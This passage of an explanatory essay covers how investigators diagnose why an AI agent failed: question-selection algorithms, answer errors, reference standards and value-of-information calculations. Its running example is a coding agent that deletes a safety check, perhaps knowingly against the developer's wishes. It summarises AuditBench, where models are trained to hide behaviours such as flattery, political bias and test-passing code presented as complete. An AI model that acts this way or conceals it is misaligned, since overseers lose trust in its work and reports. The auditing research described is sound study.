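The lists contain all the real forbidden and goal states, along with many the person doesn't care about. Picking out the states with very low or very high rewards would be simpler but less reliable, because people also use rewards to steer the robot along a route, and they leave out states they consider impossible or certain.

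The algorithm then looks for a policy that works in Dᴿ and satisfies both lists. Let x(s) be how often the policy visits state s, and give each listed state a variable d(s) ≥ 0 that records how badly the policy breaks the condition on it. The linear program, an optimisation problem in which every condition is a linear equation or inequality, is to

minimise the sum of all d(s), subject to

x(s) = d(s) for each candidate forbidden state, and

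x(s) + d(s) ≥ ε for each candidate goal state,

where the visits must also be consistent with the transition function of Dᴿ. The published version has 0 where ε stands here, but a policy that never visits a goal would satisfy that condition too, so a working program needs a small positive number.

If every d(s) is 0, the robot can meet all the possible expectations without asking anything. Otherwise, it asks about states with a positive d(s), using the form "Do I need to avoid this state?" or "Do I need to visit this one?" A "yes" turns the condition into a strict requirement and a "no" removes it. The algorithm repeats this until it finds a policy, proves that none exists, or runs out of states.

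Suppose the developer believes that the coding agent can edit only the application's own code. No plan the developer imagines includes deleting the check, so "check deleted" is a candidate forbidden state. The agent repairs the build another way without asking if it can, and otherwise asks the developer before deleting the check. After a failure, an investigator could use the same list of candidate states to decide which expectations to ask the developer about.

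Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, with five random versions of each size. The table gives the average number of questions.

| Task | Smallest grid | Second | Third | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 2.2 (4×4) | 3.2 (5×5) | 4.5 (9×9) | 14.25 (11×11) |
| Obstacles | 2.4 (4×4) | 3.0 (5×5) | 4.5 (9×9) | 11.75 (11×11) |
| Four rooms | 1.4 (5×5) | 1.8 (7×7) | 2.75 (9×9) | 4.44 (12×12) |
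| Puddle | 3.0 (5×5) | 5.0 (7×7) | 3.14 (9×9) | 2.44 (11×11) |
| Maze | 1.66 (3×3) | 1.66 (5×5) | 2.33 (7×7) | 7.5 (9×9) |

An 11×11 grid has 121 cells, so even 14 questions is a small fraction of the possible questions. An older querying method solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which infers the intended reward without asking questions, broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average.

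Two assumptions make the results look better than an investigator could expect in practice. First, the algorithm starts with a correct copy of Dᴴ, which includes the person's false beliefs. In a real incident, finding out what those beliefs are is much of the work. Second, the simulated person never answered wrongly, and the guarantee that the robot won't break any expectations depends on this. If each answer were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, about half of all 14-question runs would contain at least one wrong answer.

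### When language models do the asking

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether language models can uncover hidden goals by asking. They generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains, such as stacking blocks (Blocksworld) and delivering packages by truck (Driverlog). In each problem, they removed one to five goals from the robot's list and added two to four false facts to the person's beliefs about the starting situation. They gave a language model both versions of the problem and the plan the person expected, and asked it to name all the person's goals.

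In the first experiment, none of the four models asked a question. This is fairly weak evidence about their habits, because the prompt requested a final answer and never mentioned questions. In the second, Sikes and Sreedharan told three of the models to write questions. On average, Gemma wrote two, Qwen four and Mistral six. Another language model, DeepSeek, had the list of true goals and answered in the person's place. The table shows how often Gemma and Qwen named every goal and no wrong ones, counting only the problems they finished.

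| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking helped a lot in Blocksworld but made Qwen do worse in every other domain. The results also depended on the wording of the final prompt. With a second wording, asking improved Gemma's score in all five domains, while Qwen still did worse in Childsnack and Rovers.

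Part of the problem was how the models used the person's answers. After asking, the models more often added goals the person didn't have. With the wording in the table, the share of their answers containing extra goals rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

The simulated person was also unreliable. DeepSeek sometimes repeated the question back or mixed false statements into correct replies. Sometimes it said that there were no goals beyond those listed, although the robot had a shorter list. A human developer could easily make the same mistake by assuming that the agent had read a document they knew well. At other times DeepSeek listed every goal, which made the task too easy. Sikes and Sreedharan did not count how often each problem occurred, so the experiment gives no error rate for the simulated person or for a real one.

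### Aiming questions at what was poorly taught

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use a first diagnosis to decide what to ask. Their robot arm learns tasks from demonstrations, such as carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. People teaching the arm can't attend to everything at once, so they might carefully keep the cup away from the laptop but pay little attention to its distance from the person. An earlier method uses the demonstrations to detect which features of the task the teacher covered well and which poorly. A language model identifies features that don't matter, such as the distance to an apple.

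The robot represents the person's wishes by a weight for each feature. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features, sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero, and discards what it inferred about the poorly taught ones. It then shows the person two movements and asks which is better. The probability that the person prefers movement A to movement B is

P(A preferred) = exp(Σ βw·φ(A)) / [exp(Σ βw·φ(A)) + exp(Σ βw·φ(B))],

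where the sum runs over the features, φ is a feature's total along the movement, w is its weight, and β is how much attention the person pays to it. The robot picks the pair whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Nearly all the uncertainty is now about the poorly taught features, so the chosen movements differ mainly in those.

In simulation, this recovered the person's wishes 13.0% better than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten, averaged over 20 arrangements. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in one arrangement. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting point significantly improved the result. Telling people which feature to focus on also significantly improved it, and made the questions easier to answer. The two changes together did better than their separate effects would suggest.

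An investigator could copy this approach by first working out which parts of a request the developer had neglected, then showing the developer two patches that differ only in those parts. But when the simulated robot misdiagnosed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it threw away good information and needed extra answers to recover it. The study with people doesn't measure the effect of a wrong diagnosis, because Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct one.

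### How answers go wrong

The simplest fault in people's answers is noise. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. For certain repeated pairs, 10–18% of answers differed from the person's most common answer, and people seemed to vary more on pairs they found difficult. Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a developer can make the same mistake every time, but inconsistency makes an answer weaker evidence. If random slips reversed another 14% of the answers to Question A, the likelihood ratio of a "yes" would fall from 4 to 2.5.

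Wording can push answers in one direction. A developer who hears "Surely you didn't want the agent to delete a safety check?" is likely to say no, whatever the instruction originally allowed. Suppose this wording lowers the probability that the developer admits the deletion was acceptable from 0.8 to 0.5 if the specification was incomplete, and from 0.2 to 0.1 otherwise. An admission becomes slightly stronger evidence of an incomplete specification, as its likelihood ratio rises from 4 to 5. A denial becomes much weaker evidence against one, because its ratio moves from 0.25 to 0.56, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all. An error rate measured with one wording therefore can't safely be applied to another.

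Telling people what to focus on can help, as it did in the study with 12 people, but it also removes information. In the simulations by Merker and colleagues, the first answers about a single poorly taught feature improved the result, but further answers made it worse. The simulated people ignored every other feature, so the robot learned nothing about how to balance that feature against the others. One human participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

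When people have false beliefs about the system, answering more carefully won't remove the errors those beliefs cause. The supervisor with the two switches can answer "Which switch should the robot press?" sincerely and consistently and still be wrong. Asking several people helps only if they don't all share the false belief, and members of a team who learned about the agent from the same demonstration may all share it.

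The investigator can also have the wrong model of the person answering. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who chose between pairs of cases, and compared random questions with active learning, in which an algorithm picks each question to be as informative as possible given the earlier answers. They ran 50 simulated people in each setting, with up to 50 questions each. Active learning lost its advantage in several settings:

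- The person's preferences changed after 20 or 30 questions, and each case had ten features. Both active methods then did about as well as random questions or worse. With five features, the better of the two usually recovered.
- The person followed if-then rules, while the algorithm assumed that they added up weighted features. With few features, active learning was no better than random and sometimes worse.
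- The person's weights varied randomly from one question to the next. Active learning did about as well as random questions at almost any level of variation.

Noise did less harm when it affected only the final answer and the weights stayed fixed. The better active method then kept its lead even with a lot of noise. Actively chosen questions are therefore risky mainly when the person's standards are shifting, or when they reason in a way the investigator hasn't allowed for. This might be true of a developer who works out what they think about safety checks during the interview. These results come from simulations of moral choices, so they show how active questioning can fail but not how often it would fail with developers.

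### When two answers count as one

Asking a second expert can guard against error if that expert judges independently. In the coding-agent example, knowing disregard has a prior probability of 0.10 and a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8, so one flag raises the odds from 0.11 to 0.89, a probability of 0.47. A second, independent flag raises the odds to 7.1 and the probability to 0.88. If the second expert only repeats the first one's opinion, the probability stays at 0.47.

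Most real cases lie between full copying and full independence. Suppose the second expert copies the first expert's answer half the time and otherwise judges independently with the same accuracy. The probability that both experts flag the case is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if there was knowing disregard and 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055 if there wasn't. The combined ratio is 13, instead of 64 for independent experts, and the probability of knowing disregard is 0.59.

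*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people treat related evidence as independent, an error called correlation neglect. In the paper's mathematical model, a person has some information and receives a recommendation from an AI system that used some of the same information. The recommendation can make the person's decisions worse on average if they count the shared information twice, but not if they combine the two sources correctly. For someone who double-counts, the recommendation still helps if the overlap is small. If the overlap is moderate, a weak system makes decisions worse and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. If it is large, the person with the recommendation never outperforms both the person alone and the system alone. The model has not been fitted to data from investigators, but it applies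 to a company that has an expert and a language model read the same transcript.

Hiding the first expert's verdict from the second prevents copying, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because the same passage can mislead both. Giving them different evidence helps more. For example, one expert could read the agent's reasoning while the other sees only the files the agent opened and the commands it ran.

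### Measuring accuracy without knowing the true cause

Replacing the invented error rates with measured ones requires a reference standard, and there may not be one for the cause of an AI failure. Medicine often has the same problem. Walter and Irwig report that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test had no well-defined reference standard. They warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because this biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* points out that malaria research uses expert microscopy as the reference standard even though an individual microscopist's accuracy is usually unknown.

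The bias can be large. Suppose a company treats the expert in Question B as infallible and uses the expert's flags to judge a new test that is actually perfect. Only 47% of the flagged transcripts involve knowing disregard, so the new test agrees with the expert on only 47% of them. The company would conclude that the test has a sensitivity of 47% and reject it.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate accuracy without treating either test as the truth. Their method is a form of latent-class analysis, which treats the true condition as a hidden variable and infers it from the pattern of test results. An investigator applies two tests to everyone in two populations. Each population gives a table of four outcomes (both positive, both negative, and the two kinds of disagreement), and since the four proportions add up to 1, three of them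 are free to vary. That makes six known numbers in total. There are also six unknowns, namely the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence of the disease in each population. For example, the proportion of a population that tests positive on both is

prevalence × sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂).

The solution requires assuming that the two populations have different prevalences, that each test is equally accurate in both, and that the two tests' errors are independent given the true condition. The equations also have a second solution in which the sick and the healthy are swapped, so the investigator has to assume that at least one test is better than guessing.

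Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine, using 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. An earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture had found miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, so the method came close to those figures without using the cultures.

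A company could try this with two reviewers and two sets of transcripts, one from ordinary work and one from a model that misbehaves more often. The weak point would be the assumption that the reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose the reviewers are the two experts from before, the second of whom copies the first half the time. Each has a true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, but Hui and Walter's equations would estimate 91% and 96%, whatever the prevalences. The likelihood ratio of a flag would appear to be about 20 instead of 8. The method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so the reviewers' shared mistakes raise its estimates of how accurate they are.

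Statisticians have developed versions of the method that allow for dependent tests. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, a study of a disease in pigs, warns that the estimates always depend to some extent on the model chosen. The method can also need a lot of data. For a cattle tuberculosis test with a sensitivity of 70%, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* estimates that 50,000 samples would determine the sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points. A company might have that many transcripts, but it is unlikely to pay two experts to read them all.

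Even with a good reference standard, a study can give misleading results if its cases are too easy. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, explained that many tests had looked promising and then proved worthless partly because researchers had tried them on too narrow a range of patients, a problem now called spectrum bias. It arises easily when researchers recruit patients and healthy people separately, because they end up comparing what *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls "the sickest of the sick" with the "healthiest of the healthy". A review of 184 studies found that this design tended to overestimate a test's performance threefold, compared with recruiting everyone from one population.

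For AI failures, the easy cases are transcripts in which the agent writes that the user will object and then goes ahead. Suppose the expert flags 95% of those, but only 20% of cases in which the agent knew this and didn't write it. If the easy cases are four times as common as the others, the overall sensitivity is the 80% assumed for Question B. If the two are equally common, it falls to 57.5%, and a flag raises the probability of knowing disregard to 39% instead of 47%. Elie and Coste (2008) point out in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* that variation between groups matters when it changes the likelihood ratios, as it does here.

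The other reason Ransohoff and Feinstein gave was that researchers had not kept the test result separate from the final diagnosis. An investigation has the same fault if the panel that decides the "true" cause has already seen the expert's flag.

### Models with a known hidden behaviour

Researchers can also obtain a reference standard by creating the condition deliberately. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flatter every user, and some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests. Others, more like the coding agent, write code that does no more than pass the tests and present it as a complete solution. The researchers know which behaviour each model has, so they can mark an investigator's conclusion as right or wrong.

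The researchers taught the models each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of good concealment alone or, more strictly, by also penalising confessions. These choices gave four versions of each behaviour.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The table shows the results with some of the additional tools.

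| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied opening words forced onto the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

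The first three tools used a helper model to generate many different prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than conversation alone, partly because the investigator rarely used them or used them badly.

Some tools made the investigator worse by giving it false leads. The "honesty" intervention often caused models to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued them. In other runs, the investigator had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, Petri's summaries clearly described how one model grew more enthusiastic over a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for flattery.

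The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the gentler concealment method, but in only 22.2% of runs on models trained with conversations and the stricter method. On the harder models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluation that used only the easier models would have been far too optimistic, which is another example of spectrum bias. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which kind of training best approximates a future model's real faults.

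The researchers also caution that they planted the behaviours by narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training. Their models could therefore be easier to diagnose than real ones. On the other hand, they trained these models specifically to resist questioning, and many faulty models will not have had such training. They also note that their main results come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

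The success rates also measure only part of accuracy. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) defines an acceptable test by limits on both the chance that a misaligned agent passes and the chance that an aligned agent fails. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark gives something like a sensitivity but no specificity, and a likelihood ratio requires both. Even the sensitivity is generous, because each run allows ten guesses.

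AuditBench tests a language model as the investigator, and there is much less evidence about human investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. They note that such exercises are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

The task also differs, because an AuditBench investigator looks for a lasting habit, while a company wants to know why an agent did one particular thing. A set of failures with planted causes would be a closer reference standard. Researchers could give some agents an instruction that omits the developer's wish to keep the check, give others false documentation describing the check as obsolete, and train a third group to delete it despite knowing that the developer would object. Experts who didn't know which agents were which would read the transcripts,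 and developers would answer Question A. The results would fill in every probability in the coding-agent table, including how often an expert flags an innocent agent.

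## Working out what a question is worth

A company that had measured its reviewers' error rates would know how much to trust an answer, but not whether getting the answer was worth a person's time. That depends on what the company would do after each possible answer. The value of information is the expected loss of the best action now, minus the expected loss of the best action after the answer. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) gives the general formulas. The book was written mainly for business decisions, but its formulas apply to the coding agent unchanged.

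### Perfect and imperfect information

Let P(c) be the probability of cause c, and L(a, c) the loss from action a when c is the true cause. The expected loss of acting now is

R = minimum over actions of Σ P(c) × L(a, c).

A company that knew the cause for certain would pick the best action for that cause every time. The value of perfect information is therefore

R − Σ P(c) × (smallest loss under cause c).

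In the coding-agent example, the smallest loss under each cause is zero. Raiffa and Schlaifer call losses measured this way opportunity losses. With opportunity losses, the second term is zero, so the value of perfect information is the expected loss of the best action now.

Most answers are imperfect. Let P(y) be the probability of answer y, and P(c | y) the probability of cause c after that answer, which comes from Bayes' rule. The value of the question is

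R − Σ P(y) × [minimum over actions of Σ P(c | y) × L(a, c)],

where the outer sum runs over the possible answers. The net value is this figure minus the cost of asking.

The engineer Ronald Howard developed the same idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard imagines buying perfect information from a clairvoyant. No real investigation can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer, so the value of that answer is the most anyone should spend on one. This value is also much easier to calculate than the value of a real investigation, because calculating it doesn't require error rates.

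A question's value can't be negative if the company makes the best use of the answer, since the company could always ignore it. But asking can leave the company worse off if it uses the answer badly. Amin and colleagues treat the formula's result as an upper limit on what an imperfect decision-maker can gain.

### The two questions compared

Without asking anything, the company expects to lose 28 if it rewrites the instruction (0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 200), 20 if it adds a guard and retrains, and 36 if it suspends the agent. The guard has the lowest expected loss, so R and the value of perfect information are both 20.

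For question A, we ask the developer whether removing the check was acceptable. Half the time the answer will be "yes", and the probabilities of incomplete specification, honest mistake and knowing disregard then become 0.8, 0.16 and 0.04. After a "yes", the expected loss from rewriting the instruction is 0.16 × 20 + 0.04 × 200 = 11.2. The table gives the expected loss for every action and answer, with the best action in bold.

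| Answer | Probability | Rewrite | Guard and retrain | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question asked | – | 28.0 | **20.0** | 36.0 |
| A: developer says "yes" | 0.50 | **11.2** | 14.0 | 38.4 |
| A: developer says "no" | 0.50 | 44.8 | **26.0** | 33.6 |
| B: expert flags the transcript | 0.17 | 98.8 | 73.5 | **21.2** |
| B: expert doesn't flag it | 0.83 | 13.5 | **9.0** | 39.0 |

After Question A, the expected loss is 0.5 × 11.2 + 0.5 × 26 = 18.6, so A is worth 1.4, or 0.4 after subtracting its cost of 1. After Question B, the expert's review, the expected loss is 0.17 × 21.2 + 0.83 × 9.0 = 11.1, so B is worth 8.9, or 5.9 after subtracting its cost of 3. If the company could ask only one question, it should choose the expert's review.

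All of B's value comes from the 17% of cases in which the expert flags the transcript. The company then suspends the agent instead of adding a guard, which lowers the expected loss by 52.4, so B's value is 17% of 52.4, or 8.9. In the other 83% of cases, the company adds the guard it would have added anyway. A manager looking back over several reviews might easily conclude that most of the expert's time was wasted.

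The developer's answer can also do harm if the company misreads it. Suppose a manager takes every "no" as proof that the agent knew better, and suspends the agent. The company's expected loss is then 22.4, compared with 20 without asking. A "no" raises the probability of knowing disregard only from 0.10 to 0.16, which leaves an honest mistake four times as likely.

### Answers that can't change the action

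If the company would take the same action after every possible answer, the two terms in the formula are equal and the question is worth nothing, however accurate the answer is. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for assessing medical technology, states the principle that doctors should order a test only when the result could change how they manage the patient.

The primer's example is a patient with typical angina, chest pain that exertion reliably brings on. Over 90% of men with this history have coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.98, and a normal one lowers it to 0.76. Most doctors would start treatment at a probability well below 0.76, so they would treat the patient whatever the result. According to the primer, even a test that changes treatment is worthwhile only if the patient benefits from the change.

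The value of a question therefore depends on which actions are open to the company. Suppose a contract forbids the company to suspend the agent, so it can only rewrite the instruction or add a guard. After a flag, adding the guard still has a lower expected loss than rewriting, 73.5 against 98.8. The company would add the guard whether or not the expert flagged the transcript, so Question B would be worth nothing. Question A would still be worth 1.4, since suspension was not the best response to either of its answers.

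An investigator can often apply this test without arithmetic by writing down beforehand what the company will do after each answer. If the action is the same for every answer, the investigator doesn't need to estimate the error rates.

### Why information gain ranks the questions differently

Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the cause. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ P(c) × log₂ P(c), which comes to 1.36 bits for the three causes. Question A lowers it to 1.08 bits on average and Question B to 1.20, so A yields 0.28 bits and B yields 0.16. By this criterion the company should ask the developer.

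*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows exactly when information gain and the value of information agree. The decision has to be a forecast that gives each cause a probability, and the loss has to be the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true cause. The best forecast then states the forecaster's actual probabilities, and its expected loss is their entropy. Reducing the expected loss is therefore the same as reducing the entropy, but a company choosing a remedy faces different losses.

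Another possible aim is to name the cause correctly, treating every error as equally bad. Before any question is asked, the best guess is that the specification is incomplete, and that guess is right half the time. The table compares the three criteria.

| Criterion | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.28 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Chance of naming the right cause | 50% → 72% | 50% → 53% |
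| Value for choosing a remedy | 1.4 | 8.9 |

Although Question A is better for working out what happened, Question B is more useful for deciding what to do. Information gain doesn't account for how much damage each diagnostic error would do. Confusing incomplete specification with an honest mistake does far less damage than overlooking knowing disregard, which Question B helps to detect.

The disagreement can be much larger than this. Tuisov constructs problems in which the most informative option has an arbitrarily small fraction of the best option's value. A simple case arises when two explanations share a remedy, as a gap in the developer's knowledge and a difference in vocabulary do. If the two are equally likely sources of an incomplete specification, a question that only distinguished between them, and did so reliably, would yield 0.5 bits, more than A and B together. The answer would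 still be worth nothing, because it wouldn't change the remedy.

Information gain still limits how much a question can be worth. Tuisov proves that if losses are bounded, a question that yields little information can't be worth very much. An investigator could use this limit to discard questions whose answers would be close to random, but not to rank the rest, because with losses as high as 200, the limit is high even for a small gain in information.

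Howard had objected to information measures in decision-making for the same reason. If losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either contains the same amount of information in Claude Shannon's sense. Howard then worked through a bidding problem. A company doesn't know its own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, or its rivals' lowest bid, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. If the company bids b, it wins with probability 1 − b/2 and makes an average profit of b − 1/2 when it does, so its expected profit is

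(1 − b/2) × (b − 1/2).

Expected profit is highest at a bid of 1.25, where it is 27/96. If the company knew its own cost in advance, that would add 1/96, while knowing the rivals' lowest bid would add 27/96. Knowing the rivals' bid is worth 27 times as much, although its range of uncertainty is only twice as wide. A company that knows the rivals' bid can go just below it, or stay out when the contract isn't worth having, while knowing its own cost gives it much less control over the result.

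### When information gain is still the better guide

Many current systems choose questions by information gain. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a method for handling ambiguous requests to language models. Several models answer the request, and the program groups the answers by meaning and measures the entropy of the groups. It repeats this with a simulated reply to each candidate question, then selects the question that lowers the entropy most. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies a similar principle to agents that use tools. These methods don't require a numerical estimate of the harm from a wrong action, so they are easier to use in a system that handles every kind of request.

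The lack of a loss table is also the best theoretical argument for information gain. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) points out that a scientist planning an experiment typically has no clear utility function in mind. The results may serve decisions that nobody has thought of yet. *Active Inference with People* (2026) likewise considers information gain more suitable when the goal is knowledge, and expected utility more suitable when the experimenter prefers some outcomes to others. By that distinction, information gain suits a company that reviews old transcripts to learn how often each cause occurs, and expected utility suits one that has to decide by Friday whether to keep an agent in service.

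Some cases fall in between, because the investigator knows the possible decisions but not who will make them. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) proposes judging an experiment by the loss its designer expects when someone else acts on the data, using a decision rule the designer may be unsure about. In the coding-agent example, suppose the investigator reports to a manager who might respond to a flag by adding the guard instead of suspending the agent. Question B is worth 8.9 if the manager is willing to suspend the agent and nothing otherwise. Since the question costs 3, it is worth asking only if the chance that the manager would suspend the agent after a flag is above about 34%.

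### A trial with language models

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the decision-based approach on language models that can ask a user for clarification before acting. The model lists possible user intentions and gives each a probability. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers, re-estimates the probabilities after each one, and calculates how much better its best action would be. It then asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a fixed penalty for asking, or acts if no question is worth more than the penalty. The same calculation applies to investigating a failure that has already happened, although the task is different.

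The researchers tested their method on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient from answers to yes-or-no questions, recommending a flight, and shopping online from a vague request. The rival methods included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a cutoff. The researchers tried several settings for each rival. Without any tuning, their own method matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions.

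One pair of examples shows how the stakes affect when each method stops asking questions. A correct guess in the animal game earned 1 point, a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, and each question subtracted 0.05. In the medical case, the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information method continued to the thirteenth. In the animal game, the value-of-information method stopped after eight questions with a correct guess, though the model was only 55% confident in it. The confidence rule continued to question seventeen and gave the same answer.

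The method did less well when the cost per question was higher. In a combined version of the animal and medical tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 at a cost of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best rival. At a cost of 0.10, it scored 1.38 against the best rival's 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while asking nothing would have scored 0. A model with accurate probabilities would not, on average, score below 0 with this method, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for animals. An investigator who used a language model to estimate the priors and error rates might have the same problem.

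### What a question costs

The formulas subtract the cost of a question from its value, so both must be in the same units. Money is the obvious choice, but Raiffa and Schlaifer allow any unit that can measure both. For example, a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug could count patients cured. The director could allow for side effects by asking how much higher the new drug's cure rate would have to be to make up for them.

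A company investigating its coding agent could measure in hours of skilled work. If Question A counts as one unit and takes 15 minutes of the developer's time, the expert's review takes 45 minutes. On this scale, needlessly suspending the agent is equivalent to losing 10 hours of work. If the agent knowingly disregards people's wishes, leaving it in service with only a guard is equivalent to losing 37.5 hours, about a working week. A company that thought such an agent might destroy a month of work would have to raise that figure, which would make the expert's review worth more.

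A question takes the person's time, and the agent may also do harm if it keeps running while the company waits for an answer. Suppose an agent that knowingly disregards people's wishes does an extra 30 units of harm for each day it runs without a guard. If the prior probability that the agent is of this kind is 0.1, each day of waiting adds 3 units of expected harm. A two-day wait for the expert would add 6 units, which cancels out B's net value of 5.9. The company could pause the agent during the review, but it would then go without the agent's work.

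A fixed cost per question leaves out fatigue. The tenth question in an afternoon annoys a developer more than the first and probably gets a less careful answer. If fatigue led the expert to recognise only 60% of real cases of knowing disregard instead of 80%, the value of the review would fall from 8.9 to 5.9. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same cost, which they defend as a first approximation. They describe accurately modelling people's mental effort as a major unsolved problem. They also warn that an agent that asks too often may lose its users' trust, and they say users should be free to decline a question.

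Asking one question can also make the answer to the next less reliable. A developer who has just heard that the agent removed a safety check can no longer give an unbiased account of what they expected the agent to change. An expert who has heard that the developer is angry may read the transcript with more suspicion. If this made the expert flag 20% of innocent transcripts instead of 10%, the value of the review, judged on its own, would fall by 3.1, more than twice the value of the developer's answer. The company can avoid this loss by not telling the expert how the developer reacted.

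Medical tests can injure patients. Some people are allergic to the contrast agent that doctors inject to make blood vessels visible in a scan, and taking a tissue sample can cause bleeding. Scans also turn up incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the patient's complaint that may be harmless but lead to further tests. Asking a human expert rarely injures anyone, but it can produce incidental findings too. An expert who reads a long transcript looking for one kind of misconduct will probably notice other odd passages, and someone has to decide whether to follow them up. Doing so may expose a serious fault, or it may take a week and find nothing important. Transcripts may also contain private information, so each extra reader reduces the privacy of the people whose information it is.

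Adding these costs to the losses assumes that a loss of 150 is exactly 150 times as bad as a loss of 1. That may not hold for a small company that one large loss could bankrupt. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* discusses alternatives for people who care about risk, including the buying price, the most that someone should be willing to pay for the answer. When attitudes to risk matter, the paper advises against comparing information across decisions by how much it raises expected utility.

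### When the inputs are guesses

The priors, losses and accuracies in this arithmetic are guesses. Medicine has the same difficulty. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes doctors' estimates of the probability of a disease before testing as largely guesswork. Published studies often don't help, because they report how many patients with a disease have a symptom, but the doctor needs to know how many people with the symptom have the disease. An AI investigator could confuse the same two figures when using a collection of known cases of knowing disregard. Even if half of those cases involved a deleted safety check, the investigator still wouldn't know the probability that an agent that deleted a check did so knowingly.

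The result can depend heavily on these guesses. Suppose the true prior probability of knowing disregard is 0.02 instead of 0.10, and the other two rise in proportion to about 0.544 and 0.436. The guard is still the best action without a question, and its expected loss falls to 8.4. If the expert flags the transcript, the probability of knowing disregard rises only to 0.14. The expected loss is then 25.8 with the guard and 34.4 with suspension, so the company would keep the guard. Because the flag no longer changes the action, Question B is worth nothing and the company would waste the 3 it costs. The value of Question A rises to 2.4, because rewriting the instruction is safer when knowing disregard is rare. The company should ask the developer instead.

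The next table shows what happens to both questions when one guess changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change | Value of A (cost 1) | Value of B (cost 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Knowing disregard has a prior of 0.05 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Knowing disregard has a prior of 0.02 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Incomplete specification 0.4, honest mistake 0.5 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| Losses from missing knowing disregard are halved | 1.9 | 2.9 |
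| Losses from missing knowing disregard are doubled | 8.6 | 20.9 |
| The expert detects 60% of real cases instead of 80% | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| The expert flags 20% of innocent transcripts instead of 10% | 1.4 | 5.8 |

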